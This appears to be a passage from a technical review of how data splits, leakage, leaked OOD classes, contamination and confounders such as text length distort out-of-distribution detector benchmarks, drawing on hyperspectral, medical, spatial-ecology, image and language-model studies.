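Sometimes changing the split has no visible effect. *Skin Lesion Phenotyping via Nested Multi-modal Contrastive Learning* (2025) reports an accuracy of 91.8% on one dataset when each patient's lesions stayed on the same side of the split, compared with 91.2 ± 1.4% when they did not. For text, *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) tested detectors of rule violations. Although 68% of its test cases shared a source rule with a training case, AUROC was about the same with and without them (0.962 and 0.956). In one subject area, removing them lowered AUROC from 0.909 to 0.731, but only 31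 test cases remained.

The most likely reason for these differences is that related examples are more alike in some datasets than in others. Two pixels in the same field can have nearly the same spectrum, and successive windows can share almost all their readings. But two moles on one patient, or two cases about the same rule, may have little in common.

### Random cross-validation hides the problem

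Close agreement between the scores from different cross-validation folds doesn't show that the scores are right. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (Roth, 2026), which measured many forms of leakage on 2,047 tabular datasets, explains why. Random cross-validation scatters related items over all the folds, so every test fold contains items related to those in its training data. No fold is free of this leakage, so there is no lower score that would show the others are inflated.

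Scores can even look more precise when training and test data overlap. In Alkhatib's experiment, the random split had far more overlap between training and test patches than the separated split. Over ten runs, the 3D convolutional network's accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.80 points under the random split and 9.21 points under the separated one.

Roth could detect the leakage only by changing the split. On 14 datasets with real timestamps, Roth compared a random split with one that trained on earlier rows and tested on later ones, keeping the training sets the same size. The random split's AUROC was 0.023 higher on average, but it was higher on only 57% of the datasets. On 92 datasets of currency prices, which served as a control, the difference was −0.006. On one dataset of advertising clicks, grouped by advertisement, the gap was 0.01.

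The average of 0.023 depends heavily on a few datasets. Credit card fraud contributed a gap of 0.12 on a sample of 20,000 rows, but the gap was 0.013 on the full dataset. The gaps also reflect both real change over time, such as new kinds of fraud, and any leakage. Roth could not test grouping more widely because most public datasets no longer contain the columns that identify people or other sources.

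### Do the rankings change?

Inflated scores can change a ranking when some models gain more than others. Albzour's two classifiers gained equally and kept their order. On Salinas, however, the drop ranged from 0.074 for the weakest model to 0.228 for a convolutional network. Faghih and colleagues compared the two rankings using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, and got 0.78. The top two models and the bottom one kept their places.

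SpectralFormer, a transformer that reads a pixel's spectrum as a sequence, changed the most. With the full training set, it ranked third under the random split and eighth under the contiguous split. With equal training sets, it still fell from fourth to eighth. In that comparison, it scored almost as well as an SVM under the random split (0.955 versus 0.960) but much worse under the contiguous split (0.732 versus 0.813). Its standard deviation between training runs was only 0.013, so training noise does not explain the larger gap. But Faghih and colleagues used only one contiguous division of one scene, and dividing it differently might change the ranking.

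The ranking on the Pavia scene is less certain. The SVM rose from last place to second in Alkhatib's experiment, but the five models behind the leader were within about three points of each other, with standard deviations of five to nine points. The gap between the best and worst models shrank more clearly, from 34 points under the random split to 7 under the separated one.

The mine recordings give the strongest evidence that changing the split changes the ranking. Across all 112 configurations, the random-split ranking had a correlation of 0.33 with the new-phone ranking and 0.30 with the new-person ranking. This weak agreement came from 16 configurations that used only the total strength of the magnetic field and failed under all three splits. Without them, the correlations were −0.05 and −0.11, while the new-phone and new-person rankings still had a correlation of 0.82 with each other.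 A random split would not have helped anyone choose among the remaining 96 configurations.

Platte and colleagues found that one reason was the phone's tilt, which some configurations used as an additional input. In a second mine, adding tilt raised precision by a median of 0.010 under the random split but lowered it by 0.202 with a new phone. Tilt may help a network recognise a particular recording, which is useful only if the training set contains other windows from that recording. The configurations were all variants of one kind of network, so the result may not carry over to a comparison of quite different methods.

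Roth's work supports the idea that methods which store individual items gain most from copies. In one experiment, Roth copied test rows into the training data and divided the average gain in AUROC by its standard deviation across datasets. With 10% duplication, this ratio was 1.01 for a nearest-neighbour classifier and 0.44 for logistic regression, which fits one smooth boundary to all the data. The ratio was highest, at 1.11, for unrestricted decision trees, which can memorise every training row.

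A change in ranking does not by itself prove leakage. *Why Ranking Anomaly Detection Algorithms Isn't as Reliable as You May Think* (2026) compared seven anomaly detectors on 690 datasets and found that their ranking also changed with the choice of datasets, metric, settings and random seed. To attribute a change to the splitting method, an experimenter needs to show that the ranking changes more between methods than between repeated splits made with the same method.

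### How close does the evidence come to OOD detection?

The closest comparison comes from anomaly detection in computer logs. *Protocol-Sensitive Evaluation of Log Anomaly Detection* (2026) tested six combinations of a log representation and a model on logs from a distributed file system. The metric was average precision, which measures how well a model ranks anomalies above normal logs. Under a random split, logistic regression on message counts scored 0.991, slightly behind four other combinations. When the split kept groups of logs with related message counts together, all six scores fell, and logistic regression had the highest, at 0.867. On a second set of logs, a split by time also lowered the scores and changed which combination scored highest.

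Logistic regression learns from labelled anomalies, whereas most OOD detectors learn only from ID data, so even this evidence does not apply to them directly. In one recent case, *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) corrected a split and an OOD detector's AUROC rose from 0.326 to 0.911, but the fault in the original split was that the fit set contained a supposedly OOD class.

Some OOD benchmarks do have the kind of data that produced the large effects. *StyleGAN2-based Out-of-Distribution Detection for Medical Imaging* (2023) used 153,945 image slices from 3,234 liver scans of 456 patients, an average of 48 slices per scan, and set aside 1,000 slices as the ID test set. If the researchers chose those 1,000 at random, nearly every test slice had dozens of slices from the same scan in the training set, while the OOD slices of brains and lungs came from other scans.

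The CIFAR-10 benchmark carries much less risk. Faghih and colleagues cite a finding by Barz and Denzler that 3.3% of CIFAR-10 test images duplicate a training image. Suppose that every one of those duplicates scores below every OOD image. If a share $t$ of the ID test images are duplicates and the reported AUROC is $R$, the duplicates have raised it by at most

$$\frac{t\,(1-R)}{1-t}$$

Duplicates could account for at most 0.3 points of the kNN detector's near-OOD AUROC of 90.64%, too little to explain its 2.6-point lead over MSP. In CIFAR-100, 10% of the test images are duplicates, which could account for up to 2.2 points of an 80% AUROC, enough to change the order of closely matched detectors.

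## How should the regions be chosen, and when are they the wrong choice?

A contiguous split assigns whole regions of a source to either the fit set or the test set, so that test items have few near-copies among the fit items. The designer must decide how large to make the regions and how much data to discard between them. Poor choices can make the test too easy or too hard. Most research on these choices comes from environmental mapping, which predicts quantities such as forest biomass at unmeasured places. That research measures prediction error, so its findings apply to OOD detection only by analogy.

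### The procedure

1. State what the score should predict, such as how well the detector will work on new patients at the same hospital.
2. Identify the sources and the order of the items in each: position in a scene, time in a recording, or place in a text.
3. Estimate how far apart two items must be before they are no more alike than unrelated items.
4. Cut each source into regions longer than that distance.
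5. Discard a guard gap wherever regions from different sets meet.
6. Assign whole regions to the fit set, the threshold-setting set and the ID test set, keeping the classes balanced.
7. Repeat the test with other regions held out.
8. Publish the region and set of every item, including the discarded ones.

The claim being tested determines which data to hold out. McNamara, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing statistical learning models in wastewater-based epidemiology*, compared six models that predict norovirus levels at 152 sewage works in England. They held out groups of sewage works but not weeks, so a model tested on one works in January could train on data from other works in the same month. This split tests how well a model estimates levels in an unmeasured place during a measured period. To test predictions for the next winter, they would have had to hold out the later weeks.

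The classifier needs the same split as the detector, or MSP could benefit from the classifier's extra confidence near its training images.

### How far does similarity extend?

Researchers usually answer this with a semivariogram, a curve showing how much two items differ, on average, at each distance $h$. Pohjankukka and colleagues computed it for the quantities they wanted to predict, such as how easily water passes through soil. An OOD detector works on features, so the natural version is

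$$\gamma(h) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,E\,\lVert f(x_t) - f(x_{t+h})\rVert^2$$

For a single feature with constant mean and variance $\sigma^2$, the semivariogram equals $\sigma^2(1-\rho(h))$, where $\rho(h)$ is the autocorrelation between items a distance $h$ apart. The curve starts low because neighbours are alike, and levels off at $\sigma^2$ once items are uncorrelated. Suppose the autocorrelation in a recording is 0.9 at one second and falls by a factor of 0.9 with each further second. It reaches 0.05 after 28 seconds, so half a minute is a reasonable estimate of how far similarity extends.

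Items from the same source sometimes stay related no matter how far apart they are. Two X-rays of one patient taken years apart may still be more alike than X-rays of two different patients. One can check for this by comparing the curve at its longest distances with half the average squared distance between items from different sources. If the curve is still clearly lower, and the claim is about new sources, each region should be a whole source.

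Detectors that use different features may give different answers. A benchmark that compares them should use the longest distance, and its designer should set that distance before seeing any detector's score.

### How long should the regions be?

If two regions touch, items near the boundary still have close neighbours on the other side. When similarity extends over a distance $r$ and a region on a line has length $L$, the share of its items within $r$ of an edge is $2r/L$. This share is 100% if $L = 2r$ and 20% if $L = 10r$.

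McNamara and colleagues grouped the sewage works into blocks roughly 20 km wide, about the distance over which norovirus levels were similar. The blocks came from a regular grid, so two works on opposite sides of a grid line could be much less than 20 km apart. A guard gap would have removed such pairs.

Mahoney and colleagues tested many combinations of region size and gap on 100 artificial landscapes. Values of the predicted quantity were similar up to distances of about 25% of the map's side length. Error estimates were most accurate when the centre of each held-out region was 25% to 41% of the side length from the training data, and the best methods combined compact regions with gaps. Holding out half the map at a time removed too much training data and made the estimated error too high.

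Gaps are expensive when regions are small. If every two neighbouring regions of length $L$ on a line have a gap $g$ between them, the share of data lost is about $g/(L+g)$. With two-minute gaps, regions of 20 minutes lose 9% of a recording and regions of two minutes lose half. In a scene, a square test region with side $L$ and a gap on all four sides costs

$$(L+2g)^2 - L^2 = 4g(L+g)$$

pixels. With $L = 200$ and $g = 40$, this is 38,400 pixels, almost as many as the 40,000 in the test region.

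The discarded items can come from either side of the boundary. Pohjankukka and colleagues dropped training items near the test items, which keeps the test set whole but shrinks the fit set. They warn that with only a few large folds, the combined gaps could remove most of the training data. Dropping test items instead keeps the fit set whole, but the remaining test items come from the middle of their regions and no longer represent those regions as a whole.

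### Why separate centres are not enough

Many benchmarks cut a patch around each pixel and assign the patch to the region that contains its centre, so patches from different regions can overlap. For example, an 11 × 11 patch extends five pixels from its centre in every direction, so two patches centred ten pixels apart in the same row share a column of pixels. Patches of $P \times P$ pixels overlap unless their centres are at least $P$ pixels apart horizontally or vertically.

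The library described in *A PyTorch Library for Hyperspectral Image Models* (Rachamalla, Kaushik and colleagues, 2026) divides the labelled areas of 24 hyperspectral scenes into training, validation and test regions. With 11 × 11 patches, between 6.7% and 81.6% of a scene's validation and test patches shared at least one pixel with a training patch, and the median across scenes was 23.5%. The library's guard band removes all of these patches.

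The worst case was Indian Pines, a farmland scene of small fields. Because the library divides each class separately, a test field of one crop can lie right next to a training field of another. The guard band leaves only about 900 of roughly 4,800 validation and test patches to cover 16 classes. Larger regions that ignored field boundaries would lose fewer patches but make it harder to include every class in every set.

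These figures describe only the geometry, because the accuracies that Rachamalla and colleagues report for 55 models come from random splits. Removing shared pixels is only a minimum requirement, since two adjacent patches in the same wheat field can share no pixels and still look almost identical. The gap should therefore be at least as long as both the distance over which items share data and the distance over which they resemble each other.

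### Three examples

The distances in this table are invented, but they show how the same steps apply to different sources.

| | Aerial farmland scene | Vibration recording of a pump | News archive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | Works on other fields in the district | Works at other times on this pump | Works on next year's news |
| Items | Patches of 11 × 11 pixels | Windows of 10 seconds | Passages of 200 words |
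| Order | Row and column | Time | Date, then place in the article |
| Similarity extends over | 40 pixels | 2 minutes | The whole article, and a month of follow-up stories |
| Region | Block of 200 × 200 pixels | 20 minutes | All articles from one year |
| Guard gap | 40 pixels between patch centres | 2 minutes between window starts | One month |
| Held out | Each block in turn | Each region in turn | Each later year, with only earlier years in the fit set |

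Newspapers reprint agency stories, sometimes months later, so two nearly identical passages can be far apart in the news archive. The designer should also look for such copies and either keep each group together or delete all but one. When no order predicts which items are alike, an alternative to cutting regions is to group items by their features, as Patil and colleagues did for photographs.

### Assigning and rotating regions

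Every ID class in the test set must also appear in the fit set. If a scene's only celery field falls in the test region, the detector is fitted without any celery and should flag it, but the benchmark would count each flag as a mistake.

Assigning whole regions to the training or test set makes it hard to keep the split balanced. Rachamalla and colleagues' library assigns the largest fields first and cuts a class into strips if it has only one field. The target was to put 20% of each scene in the test set, but only 10.4% of one scene, Salinas, ended up there, and one class missed its target by 22.8 percentage points. If a class has fewer than five training or test samples, the library moves samples between regions and prints a record of every move. These moves can bring back the leakage that the split was meant to remove, so a benchmark should publish the record.

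The regions used to set the threshold should be as far from the fit set as the test regions are. If they are closer, the threshold will be too low, as it is when it is set on the fit set itself. OOD items from the same sources as the ID data should also be this far from the fit set, because being closer lowers their scores too.

A single division of the data may happen to suit one detector, so step 7 repeats the test with other regions held out. The designer should calculate an AUROC for each round and average the AUROCs rather than pool the scores, because scores from detectors with different fit sets may not be on the same scale. Repeating the training cannot replace rotating the regions. In Rachamalla and colleagues' library, all training runs on a scene use the same regions, so the standard deviation between runs does not reflect the choice of regions.

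*ShadowTransfer* (Mittal, Yeh and Ukkusuri, 2026), a benchmark for finding shadows in aerial photographs, holds out Chicago, Miami and Phoenix in turn. It also gives the city, coordinates and source photograph of every image, so anyone who disagrees with the split can make another.

### Checking a finished split

A designer can find many faults before training any model. Rachamalla and colleagues' library includes a tool that counts overlapping patches using only the label map. A designer can also measure the distance from each ID test item to its nearest fit item, in the source and in feature space, and compare these distances with those expected in use.

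The Wasserstein distance summarises the comparison. For two lists of equal length, it is the average absolute difference between values of the same rank. Suppose four test X-rays lie at feature distances of 2, 3, 3 and 4 from their nearest fit X-rays, while four X-rays from new patients lie at 6, 7, 9 and 10. The differences are 4, 4, 6 and 6, so the Wasserstein distance is 5. The split is too easy because the test X-rays are all closer to the fit X-rays than those from new patients are.

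Two-sample tests check something else, namely whether two sets of data have the same distribution. Mittal and colleagues used several to compare the training and test images within each city, at each of two resolutions:

- A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compared the amount, number and size of the shadows. Its statistic is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, and they flagged significant gaps above 0.15.
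- A linear classifier tried to tell training images from test images by their features. They flagged an AUROC above 0.7.
- A test called maximum mean discrepancy compared the features of the two sets as a whole.
- A comparison of coordinates included the average distance from a test image to the nearest training image.

Five of the six combinations passed. The exception was the high-resolution Chicago images, where the linear classifier reached an AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.51 to 0.62 for the other five. The Chicago test images at that resolution came only from places photographed at both resolutions. Shadows covered 12.3% of the average test image and 10.3% of the average training image.

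A leaky split can pass the first three of these tests. If a hospital has ten X-rays per patient and splits the images at random, the fit and test sets have almost the same distribution because they contain the same patients. Only the distances to the nearest fit items would reveal the leak. A good contiguous split may fail a two-sample test because its regions differ. The tests also assume independent items. Thousands of similar patches from a few regions violate that assumption and can make a trivial difference look significant, so the size of a difference is more informative than its p-value.

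### Does a new region still count as in-distribution?

Suppose a detector's AUROC is 95% under a random split and 75% when whole regions are held out. Near-copies of training data in the test set may have inflated the first figure. But the held-out regions may differ from the rest of the data, such as by having drier soil or a different camera. In that case, the ID test set is unusually hard, and the 75% may underestimate how well the detector would perform in its intended use.

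Whether such a region counts as ID depends on what the designer wants the system to handle. Zhang and colleagues, for example, chose to count blurred and restyled photographs as ID. For the hospital, a new patient's X-rays are clearly ID. X-rays from another hospital's scanner are ID if the developer plans to sell the system there. If not, the hospital may want the detector to flag them.

The classifier's accuracy in the new region can help with this decision. Flagging the region's images is a useful warning if the classifier fails there, but only creates extra work if it performs as well there as elsewhere. The cities in *ShadowTransfer* are an intermediate case. Models trained on two cities and tested on the third scored 3.5 to 7.8 points lower, on a scale of 100, than models trained in the test city. They were also much less confident about pixels that were in shadow. Mittal and colleagues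 did not test OOD detectors, but one based on confidence would probably give the new city's images higher OOD scores. A benchmark that treats the city as ID would count the resulting flags as false alarms, even though they might be useful to someone relying on the shadow maps.

A linear classifier like that of Mittal and colleagues can help explain a low AUROC. If it cannot distinguish the held-out regions from the fit set, the regions are probably not shifted much, and the drop more likely comes from the loss of near-copies. If it distinguishes them easily, at least part of the drop may come from a real shift. The classifier also needs a contiguous split, with some regions for training and others for testing, or near-copies will inflate its score too.

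### The dispute over spatial cross-validation

Ecologists have argued for years about when to hold out regions. *Moving Beyond Spatial and Random Cross-Validation in Environmental Modelling* (Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer, 2026) summarises the dispute. On one side, Roberts and colleagues (2017) and Ploton and colleagues (2020) argue that test points should be independent of the training points. A test point close to the training data shows only how well the model predicts nearby places, and it cannot reveal overfitting to local patterns because the test data contain the same patterns. When Ploton and colleagues mapped forest biomass in central Africa, their model appeared to explain from 14% to 53% of the variation, depending on how they tested it.

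Wadoux and colleagues (2021) replied in *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy*. When the training points cover the whole map, almost every place the model has to predict is near one of them. Holding out a whole block removes those nearby points and tests the model on predictions far from any data, which the finished map never requires. In their simulation, spatial cross-validation severely overestimated the error when the training points were spread at random or nearly so. They recommended testing on a fresh random sample of places from the map, with random cross-validation as a possible fallback, and avoiding spatial cross-validation altogether. But their results also showed that random cross-validation makes a map look much too accurate when the training points are clustered.

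Linnenbrink and colleagues repeated and extended this simulation, using biomass in part of the Amazon basin. They knew the simulated value at every location, so they could compare each method's estimate of the model's error with the actual error. They placed the training points in four ways: at random over the whole map, with some areas left out, in a few clusters, or in a different region from the one they wanted to predict. For each arrangement, they trained a model on 28 variables, such as climate and satellite measurements, and repeated the experiment 100 times.

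Random cross-validation worked well when the points were placed at random, but it underestimated the error when they left gaps on the map. Block cross-validation tested the model further from its training data than actual use did in every arrangement of points except the last, and it greatly overestimated the error for randomly placed points.

They propose choosing the folds based on where the model will be used. A method called k-fold nearest-neighbour distance matching measures how far each place on the map is from its nearest training point. It then searches for folds that put the held-out points at similar distances from the remaining data. The folds come out almost random when the training points cover the map evenly, and resemble blocks when the points are clustered. The method gave reliable estimates in the first three arrangements.

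In the fourth arrangement, all three kinds of cross-validation overestimated performance because the new region had conditions absent from the training data, which no split of the existing points could reproduce. Linnenbrink and colleagues therefore recommend making claims only about the "area of applicability", the places similar enough to the training data.

That recommendation amounts to using an OOD detector. It measures how far a place is from the training data in the 28 variables, and excludes the place if the distance exceeds a threshold taken from cross-validation. The area was much smaller when the threshold came from random cross-validation than when it came from the other methods, which supports the earlier advice about which data to use for setting the threshold.

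Mahoney and colleagues' results seem to contradict those of Wadoux and colleagues, but both can be right because they measured different errors. Wadoux and colleagues wanted the error on the same map, whereas Mahoney and colleagues wanted the error on other, entirely separate landscapes. In Mahoney and colleagues' simulation, random cross-validation estimated an average error of 0.44, when the true figure was 0.72. They say that their results may not apply to the accuracy of a map.

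The objection also applies to rankings of OOD detectors, because an unnecessary contiguous split can be as unfair to nearest-neighbour detectors as a leaky random split is to their competitors. In the example with five regions on a line, holding out whole regions put detector B ahead of A, the nearest-neighbour detector. But if the system will only ever receive inputs from those five regions, A is better, and the contiguous split ranks the two detectors in the wrong order.

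### Matching the split to the use

The distance between the fit and test data should match the distance expected in use. A hospital that will see new patients should hold out all the data from some patients, while an engineer looking for faults in existing recordings can split them at random. If a sample of real inputs is available, even without labels, the designer can measure its distances to the fit set and choose a split that reproduces them.

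Often nobody knows how far future inputs will be from the fit set, or they will be a mixture. A benchmark should then report both splits. AUROC is an average over ID items, so for a given detector and OOD test set, if a share $w$ of future ID items have close neighbours in the fit set and the rest come from new regions,

$$\text{AUROC in use} = w \cdot \text{AUROC}_{\text{near}} + (1-w)\cdot \text{AUROC}_{\text{new}}$$

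A detector with an AUROC of 95% on near items and 85% on new regions would have 93% if four-fifths of its ID inputs were near, because the AUROC for a mixture is the weighted average of the two. A detector that wins under both splits therefore wins for every mixture. If each detector wins one split, the weighted average gives the mixture at which they tie. In the five-region example, A led by 0.30 when the test items had neighbours and trailed by 0.475 when they had none, so A is the better choice if more than about 61% of inputs have neighbours. FPR@95 can't be averaged this way because its threshold depends on the whole mixture.

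The two splits should differ only in how close the fit data are to the test data. *ShadowTransfer* is a good example. Each city has one set of 150 test images per resolution, and the model trains on 450 images either from that city or from the other two. Because the test images and the amount of training data stay the same, neither can explain the gap between the two scores.

With enough data, a designer can also report the AUROC for several gap lengths, so that readers can look up the distance that applies to them. Pohjankukka and colleagues plotted prediction error against distance in this way, then tested the curve on 72 pairs of areas by using one area to predict the error in the other. The estimates were nearly unbiased at distances of 150 to 340 metres, too pessimistic at shorter distances and too optimistic at longer ones. At longer distances, even a contiguous split can therefore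 make a detector look better than it will be in use.

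## What else can distort the comparison?

A benchmark can hold out the right regions and still rank detectors wrongly. The fit set may include a class that the benchmark counts as OOD, or ID objects may be in the OOD test set. The ID and OOD test sets may differ in some irrelevant way, such as text length. A developer may have chosen a detector's settings using the test labels.

### A supposed OOD class in the fit set

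A benchmark that uses one class of a dataset as OOD data must keep that class out of both the classifier's training set and the fit set. The document benchmark in *Decodable but Not Detectable* counted memos as OOD, although the model had trained on memos and the fit set contained them. The detector switched off random parts of the network, recorded how the network's features changed, and flagged documents for which the changes were unusual. The benchmark lowered the detector's score for correctly treating memos as in-distribution.

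Removing the memos and retraining the model changed the scores of all three detectors. The table gives average AUROCs over five training runs. Its last row is not a detector but a linear classifier that learns from labelled examples of memos and other documents:

| Method | Memos in the fit set | Memos removed, model retrained |
|---|---|---|
| Detector under test | 0.326 | 0.911 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.555 | 0.937 |
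| kNN | 0.634 | 0.924 |
| Classifier with labels | 1.000 | 0.985 |

One might expect a leaked class to score exactly 0.5, since the detector has no reason to find it unusual. That holds only on average. Suppose the fit set covers $K$ classes with equal numbers of test items, and let $p_{cd}$ be the probability that a random item of class $c$ scores higher than one of class $d$, ties counting half. If the benchmark calls class $c$ OOD and leaves it in the fit set, then

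$$\text{AUROC}_c = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{d \neq c} p_{cd}$$

Because $p_{cd} + p_{dc} = 1$, the average of $\text{AUROC}_c$ over all $K$ classes is 0.5 for any detector. A class near the middle of the data scores below 0.5, and an outlying class scores above it. Memos resemble several other kinds of document, so they probably lay near the middle.

A programming error can do the same damage. *What Remains Without Leaking Test Labels?* (Lu and Yan, 2026) reports one in UB-GOLD, a benchmark for detecting unusual graphs, such as molecules with atoms as nodes and bonds as edges. In two of its toxicity datasets, active molecules count as anomalies at test time. The loading code numbered whichever label came first in the training file 0, and selected the molecules numbered 1 for training. Both files began with an inactive molecule, so the detectors were trained on active molecules as the normal class.

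### A test for leaked classes

*Decodable but Not Detectable* proposes a test for such leaks that needs no retraining. It raises an alarm if two things are true of the supposed OOD class:

- A linear classifier with access to the labels separates the class from the ID data with an AUROC of at least 0.95.
- Neither the Mahalanobis detector nor the kNN detector reaches 0.65.

The reasoning is that a network trained on a class has learned to separate it from others, so a linear classifier given labels can identify it easily, while a detector fitted on the class scores it as normal. A class that is new but hard to detect should also be harder for the linear classifier. For example, in a collection of newsgroup posts, detectors scored only 0.51 to 0.60 on posts about Macintosh hardware, which were not in the model's training data. The linear classifier scored 0.882, low enough that the test correctly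 did not flag the class.

The main trial used four image classifiers, two trained on CIFAR-10 and two on CIFAR-100. The test found 18 of 20 deliberate leaks (95% confidence interval 70% to 97%) and passed 31 of 32 clean settings (95% confidence interval 84% to 99%). These intervals are too narrow to describe how the test would perform on other benchmarks, because all 52 settings reuse the same four classifiers.

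Both missed leaks involved the CIFAR-10 class "cat". Cats lay far enough from the other classes for a detector to reach 0.78 on one network and 0.76 on the other, even with cats in the fit set. The formula above predicts such misses, since some classes must score above 0.5. The false alarm came from a CIFAR-100 classifier with CIFAR-10 as OOD data. CIFAR-100's narrow classes overlap heavily with CIFAR-10's broad ones, so detection is hard on this pair even without a leak.

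Across 24 standard pairs of ID and OOD image datasets, the test flagged only that same pair. This is reassuring about the standard pairs, but an alarm doesn't prove a leak. Suppose one split in fifty has a leak and the rates from the trial hold. Among 1,000 splits, the test would find 18 of the 20 leaks but also flag about 31 of the 980 clean splits, so most alarms would be false. The test also performed poorly on the memo leak that inspired it. Using the network's ordinary features, it raised an alarm in only two of five training runs. It detected the leak clearly only when it used the original detector's measurements.

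Comparing the list of OOD classes with the labels in the fit set is simpler and more reliable than the statistical test, which is useful mainly when those labels are missing or the two lists use different names. If an alarm occurs, the auditor can delete the suspect class from the fit set and run the detectors again. In the trial's 20 matched cases, the better detector's AUROC was between 0.25 and 0.78 with the class in the fit set, and between 0.81 and 1.00 without it.

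Deleting the class from the fit set confirms a leak but does not fully repair the benchmark. The classifier was still trained on the class, so MSP would remain high on those items. Its features also separate the class better than they would a truly new one. A fair final score requires retraining the classifier without the class, which is how the memo benchmark reached 0.911.

### ID objects in the OOD test set

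The opposite mistake is to include ID objects in the OOD test images. Bitterwolf, Mueller and Hein (2023) inspected samples from eleven popular OOD datasets for ImageNet-1K and found such objects in them. *Decodable but Not Detectable* reports that in some datasets, more than half of the images showed ID objects. Bitterwolf and colleagues then released NINCO, the hand-checked near-OOD set in OpenOOD's ImageNet-1K benchmark.

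Contamination can change a ranking as well as lower the scores. Let $c$ be the share of OOD test images that really show ID objects, $A$ the detector's AUROC on the true OOD images, and $B$ its AUROC on the contaminating ones. Then

$$\text{reported AUROC} = (1-c)\,A + c\,B$$

A detector that scores the contaminating images like ordinary ones has $B$ = 50%. If this is true of every detector, their order stays the same and the gaps between them shrink. But a detector that is sensitive to unfamiliar lighting or image quality may flag the contaminating images because they come from a different collection, and these false alarms raise its score. If $c$ is 20%, a detector with $A$ = 90% and $B$ = 50% gets 82%, while a worse one with $A$ = 88% and $B$ = 70% gets 84.4%.

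*Fi-ImageNet-1k* gives some idea of the size of the problem. It reports FPR@95 for one strong classifier, using the best of 21 detectors on each dataset. The rate ranged from 1.2% to 48.2% on the eleven full datasets, with an unweighted average of 22.6%. It was 12.2% on the images that remained after the inspection, pooled into one set. Contamination would produce a drop like this, because a good detector accepts about 95% of ID objects, and each one it accepts in an OOD dataset counts as an error. However, the pooled set may give the eleven datasets unequal weight, so the two averages are not strictly comparable.

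### OOD images from inside ImageNet

Removing ID objects does not make the two test sets alike in other ways. NINCO's images were not collected through the same process as ImageNet's, and a detector might exploit differences in how people found and selected the pictures. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* avoids this by taking OOD images from ImageNet's own validation set, where some mislabeled pictures belong to none of the 1,000 classes. For example, ImageNet labels a fish called a Denison barb as an electric ray.

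An earlier project, ReImageNet, had relabelled all 50,000 validation images and left 2,597 without a class. Two annotators independently examined each of these images, along with its original label, a description written by a language model, reverse image search results, and pictures of the ImageNet classes most likely to be confused with it. If they disagreed, a third annotator joined them, and they gave a verdict only if all three agreed.

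| ReImageNet's verdict | Images | Confirmed OOD | Showed an ImageNet class | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ImageNet class | 474 | 205 | 197 | 72 |
| Uncertain | 2,123 | 450 | 765 | 908 |
| Total | 2,597 | 655 | 962 | 980 |

ReImageNet's annotators had said that the 197 images in the top row showed no ImageNet class, but two-fifths of their verdicts of this kind were wrong. Checking a near-OOD set reliably therefore takes more than one person and a category for cases that nobody can settle.

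The 655 confirmed images are very hard. The strong classifier mentioned above, again with its best detector, had an FPR@95 of 65.0% on them, compared with 16.9% on NINCO. That gap is far too large to be due to the set's small size, but differences in collection may not explain all of it. The images are unusually confusing because they were chosen from those that ImageNet's original annotators mistook for one of the classes. More than half show a close relative of the labeled class, such as a different breed or a related species.

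A mild version of the memo leak may also occur. ImageNet's training set probably contains mistakes like those in its validation set, because people built both in much the same way. If some training images labelled "electric ray" show Denison barbs, the classifier has learned to label such fish as electric rays, and the fit set contains them too. Checking the training images closest to each of the 655 would show how often this happens.

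### Time and text length

A nuisance variable is a property that differs between the ID and OOD test sets but is irrelevant to what the detector is supposed to recognise. One example is how an image came to be in its collection. Others, such as time and length, are easier to study because anyone can measure them exactly.

In *OOD-RL-Bench*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) tested detectors on a program that lands a simulated spacecraft. Each run lasted up to 500 steps, and a fault such as a noisy sensor or a stuck engine began at step 166. Each detector scored every step. If detectors are judged by comparing scores from before and after the fault began, a score that rises during every landing would do well even if nothing went wrong.

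Mittag and colleagues compared each step after the fault with the same step of a fault-free run that had the same random seed. One of their eight detectors, which measures how quickly nearby paths drift apart, had done well when early steps served as the normal data, because its scores differed between early and late steps even in fault-free runs. With matched steps, its AUROC fell to 0.539, averaged over nine kinds of fault, while the best detector reached 0.874.

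Mittag and colleagues also report a "null" AUROC, which treats the later steps of a fault-free run as if they were anomalous. A value far from 0.5 means that the scores drift over the run. Subtracting the null value from the ordinary AUROC and adding 0.5 corrects for this drift, but it is cruder than matching times. If a detector had a null AUROC of 0.8, its corrected AUROC could never exceed 0.7, even if it separated faulty steps from fault-free ones perfectly at every point in the run. They therefore use the correction as a diagnostic and base their main results on matched times.

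Text length causes similar trouble for detectors that look inside language models. Some of them use attention, the weights with which a model combines information from earlier words, or more exactly from earlier tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At position $t$ in a text, the weights cover $t$ tokens, and their entropy, which measures how evenly they are spread, can be at most $\log t$. Averaged over a text of $T$ tokens, the maximum is

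$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log t \approx \log T - 1$$

The exact average entropy is 2.97 for 50 tokens and 4.10 for 160 tokens, so a longer text can get a higher entropy regardless of its topic.

Saghir (2026), in *How Language Models Process Out-of-Distribution Inputs*, examined how much input length matters when detecting toxic messages, hate speech, spam, and jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety rules). The jailbreak prompts were about 3.2 times as long as the normal ones. Token count alone gave an AUROC of 0.874 on jailbreaks and 0.919 on spam.

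To remove the effect of length, Saghir sorted the texts into ten bins by length and kept equal numbers of ID and OOD texts in each bin. For example, suppose there are only two bins, with 80 of 100 ID texts in the short bin and 80 of 100 OOD texts in the long bin. A detector scores every long text above every short one and gives texts in the same bin equal scores. The OOD text scores higher in 64% of ID-OOD pairs and ties in 32%, so the AUROC is 80%. Matching keeps 20 ID and 20 OOD texts in each bin, and the AUROC drops to 50%.

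After matching, two published attention-based detectors averaged 0.491 and 0.511 over the four tasks, and plain attention entropy averaged 0.527. The confidence score of WildGuard, a safety filter, fell from 0.80 to 0.54. Detectors built on other measurements did better, including one that tracks how the model's internal state changes from layer to layer, which averaged 0.721.

Matching also separated two detectors that had looked equally good. Saghir ran a kNN detector on the model's first layer and on its last, and got these AUROCs for jailbreaks:

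| Features used by kNN | All texts | Length-matched texts |
|---|---|---|
| First layer | 0.759 | 0.389 |
| Last layer | 0.745 | 0.684 |

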